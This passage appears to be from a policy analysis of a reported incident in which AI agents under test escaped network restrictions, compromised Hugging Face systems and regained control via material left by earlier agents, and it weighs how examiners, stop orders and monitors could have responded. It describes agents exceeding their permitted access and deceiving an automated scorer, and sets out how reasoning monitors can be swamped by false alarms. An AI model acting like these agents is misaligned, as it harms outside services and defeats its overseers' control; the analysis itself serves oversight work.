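The attack also happened mostly over a weekend. Keeping one examiner on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. A team of six would have had little time left for other work.

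Examiners could have been more useful after the attack. Hugging Face alerted the authorities before anyone identified OpenAI, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An examiner who knew about the events of 5 July might have suspected a connection when Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the link.

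The Office could then have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests and preserve the evidence. The order would have needed to cover more than the first model, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model used material left by the earlier agents to regain control of the same service.

The examiners could also have investigated OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI limited the METR investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded the company's response. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Examiners with a legal right of access would not depend on such invitations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead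 or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyse training data.

OpenAI would still have run the tests, repaired its systems and chosen what to monitor. The examiner regime would have given officials several chances to intervene, but they would have had to recognise the danger and reject the company's assurances.

### Where someone has to judge

The table lists where the written rules do not settle the case. A drafting gap is one that a legislature could close with clearer wording, while a scientific gap needs a measurement or method that nobody has yet.

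| Question the rule leaves open | Regime | Who judges | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does fooling an automated scorer count as deceiving the developer? | Disclosure, testing | OpenAI, then a court | Drafting |
| Did OpenAI design the test to elicit "this behavior"? | Disclosure, testing | OpenAI, then a court | Drafting |
| Did the deception demonstrate materially higher catastrophic risk? | Disclosure, testing | OpenAI, then a court | Scientific, though a better trigger avoids it |
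| Did OpenAI know enough to start the clock when only its on-call staff knew? | All three | OpenAI, then a court | Drafting |
| Is a version with reduced safeguards a new model that CAISI must test? | Testing | CAISI | Drafting |
| Would reasonable monitoring have revealed the May access? | Examiner | The Office, then a court | Both |
| Did the 27 June alert show a material risk of catastrophe? | Examiner | The Office | Scientific |
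| Were the repairs of 5 and 6 July good enough? | Examiner | Examiners and the Office | Scientific |
| Which models should a stop order cover? | Examiner | The Office | Drafting |
| When is it safe to resume? | Examiner | The Office, or a judge if OpenAI objects | Scientific |

Four additions would close most of the drafting gaps.

1. Incident and safeguard duties apply to every model a developer runs, including one in training or under test, whether or not the developer plans to release it.
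2. A developer knows a fact when any employee responsible for security, safety or incident response knows it.
3. A developer must suspend a test if an agent gets past a network restriction. It may resume only after an examiner has checked the repairs and agreed in writing.
4. A stop order covers every model that can reach the affected systems, unless the order says otherwise.

Under the third addition, an examiner outside OpenAI would have had to approve the restart on 7 July. The examiner could still have made the wrong decision, because there is no reliable test of whether an isolated environment will contain agents that can find unknown flaws.

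Another unsolved scientific problem is noticing dangerous behaviour in time. OpenAI plans to rely heavily on software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to suspicious activity. cep argues that nobody has dealt with the base-rate problem, in which false alarms vastly outnumber real ones because dangerous behaviour is rare.

Suppose a company has a million agent runs a day and ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 1,010 alerts, roughly ten of them real. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 505 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule is sensible, but with so many false alarms, staff might start dismissing alerts too quickly.

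It is also hard to tell when a model is safe enough to use again. OpenAI found that using its commercial setup and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test more than a hundredfold. If 1,200 of 40,000 agents would otherwise have misbehaved, a hundredfold reduction would leave 12, which may still be too many when one agent can share a discovery with all the others.

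Investigators struggled with the amount of evidence even after the attack. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. A statute can give examiners the same records on the first day, but the examiners would need better tools to understand them before a 14-day order expired.
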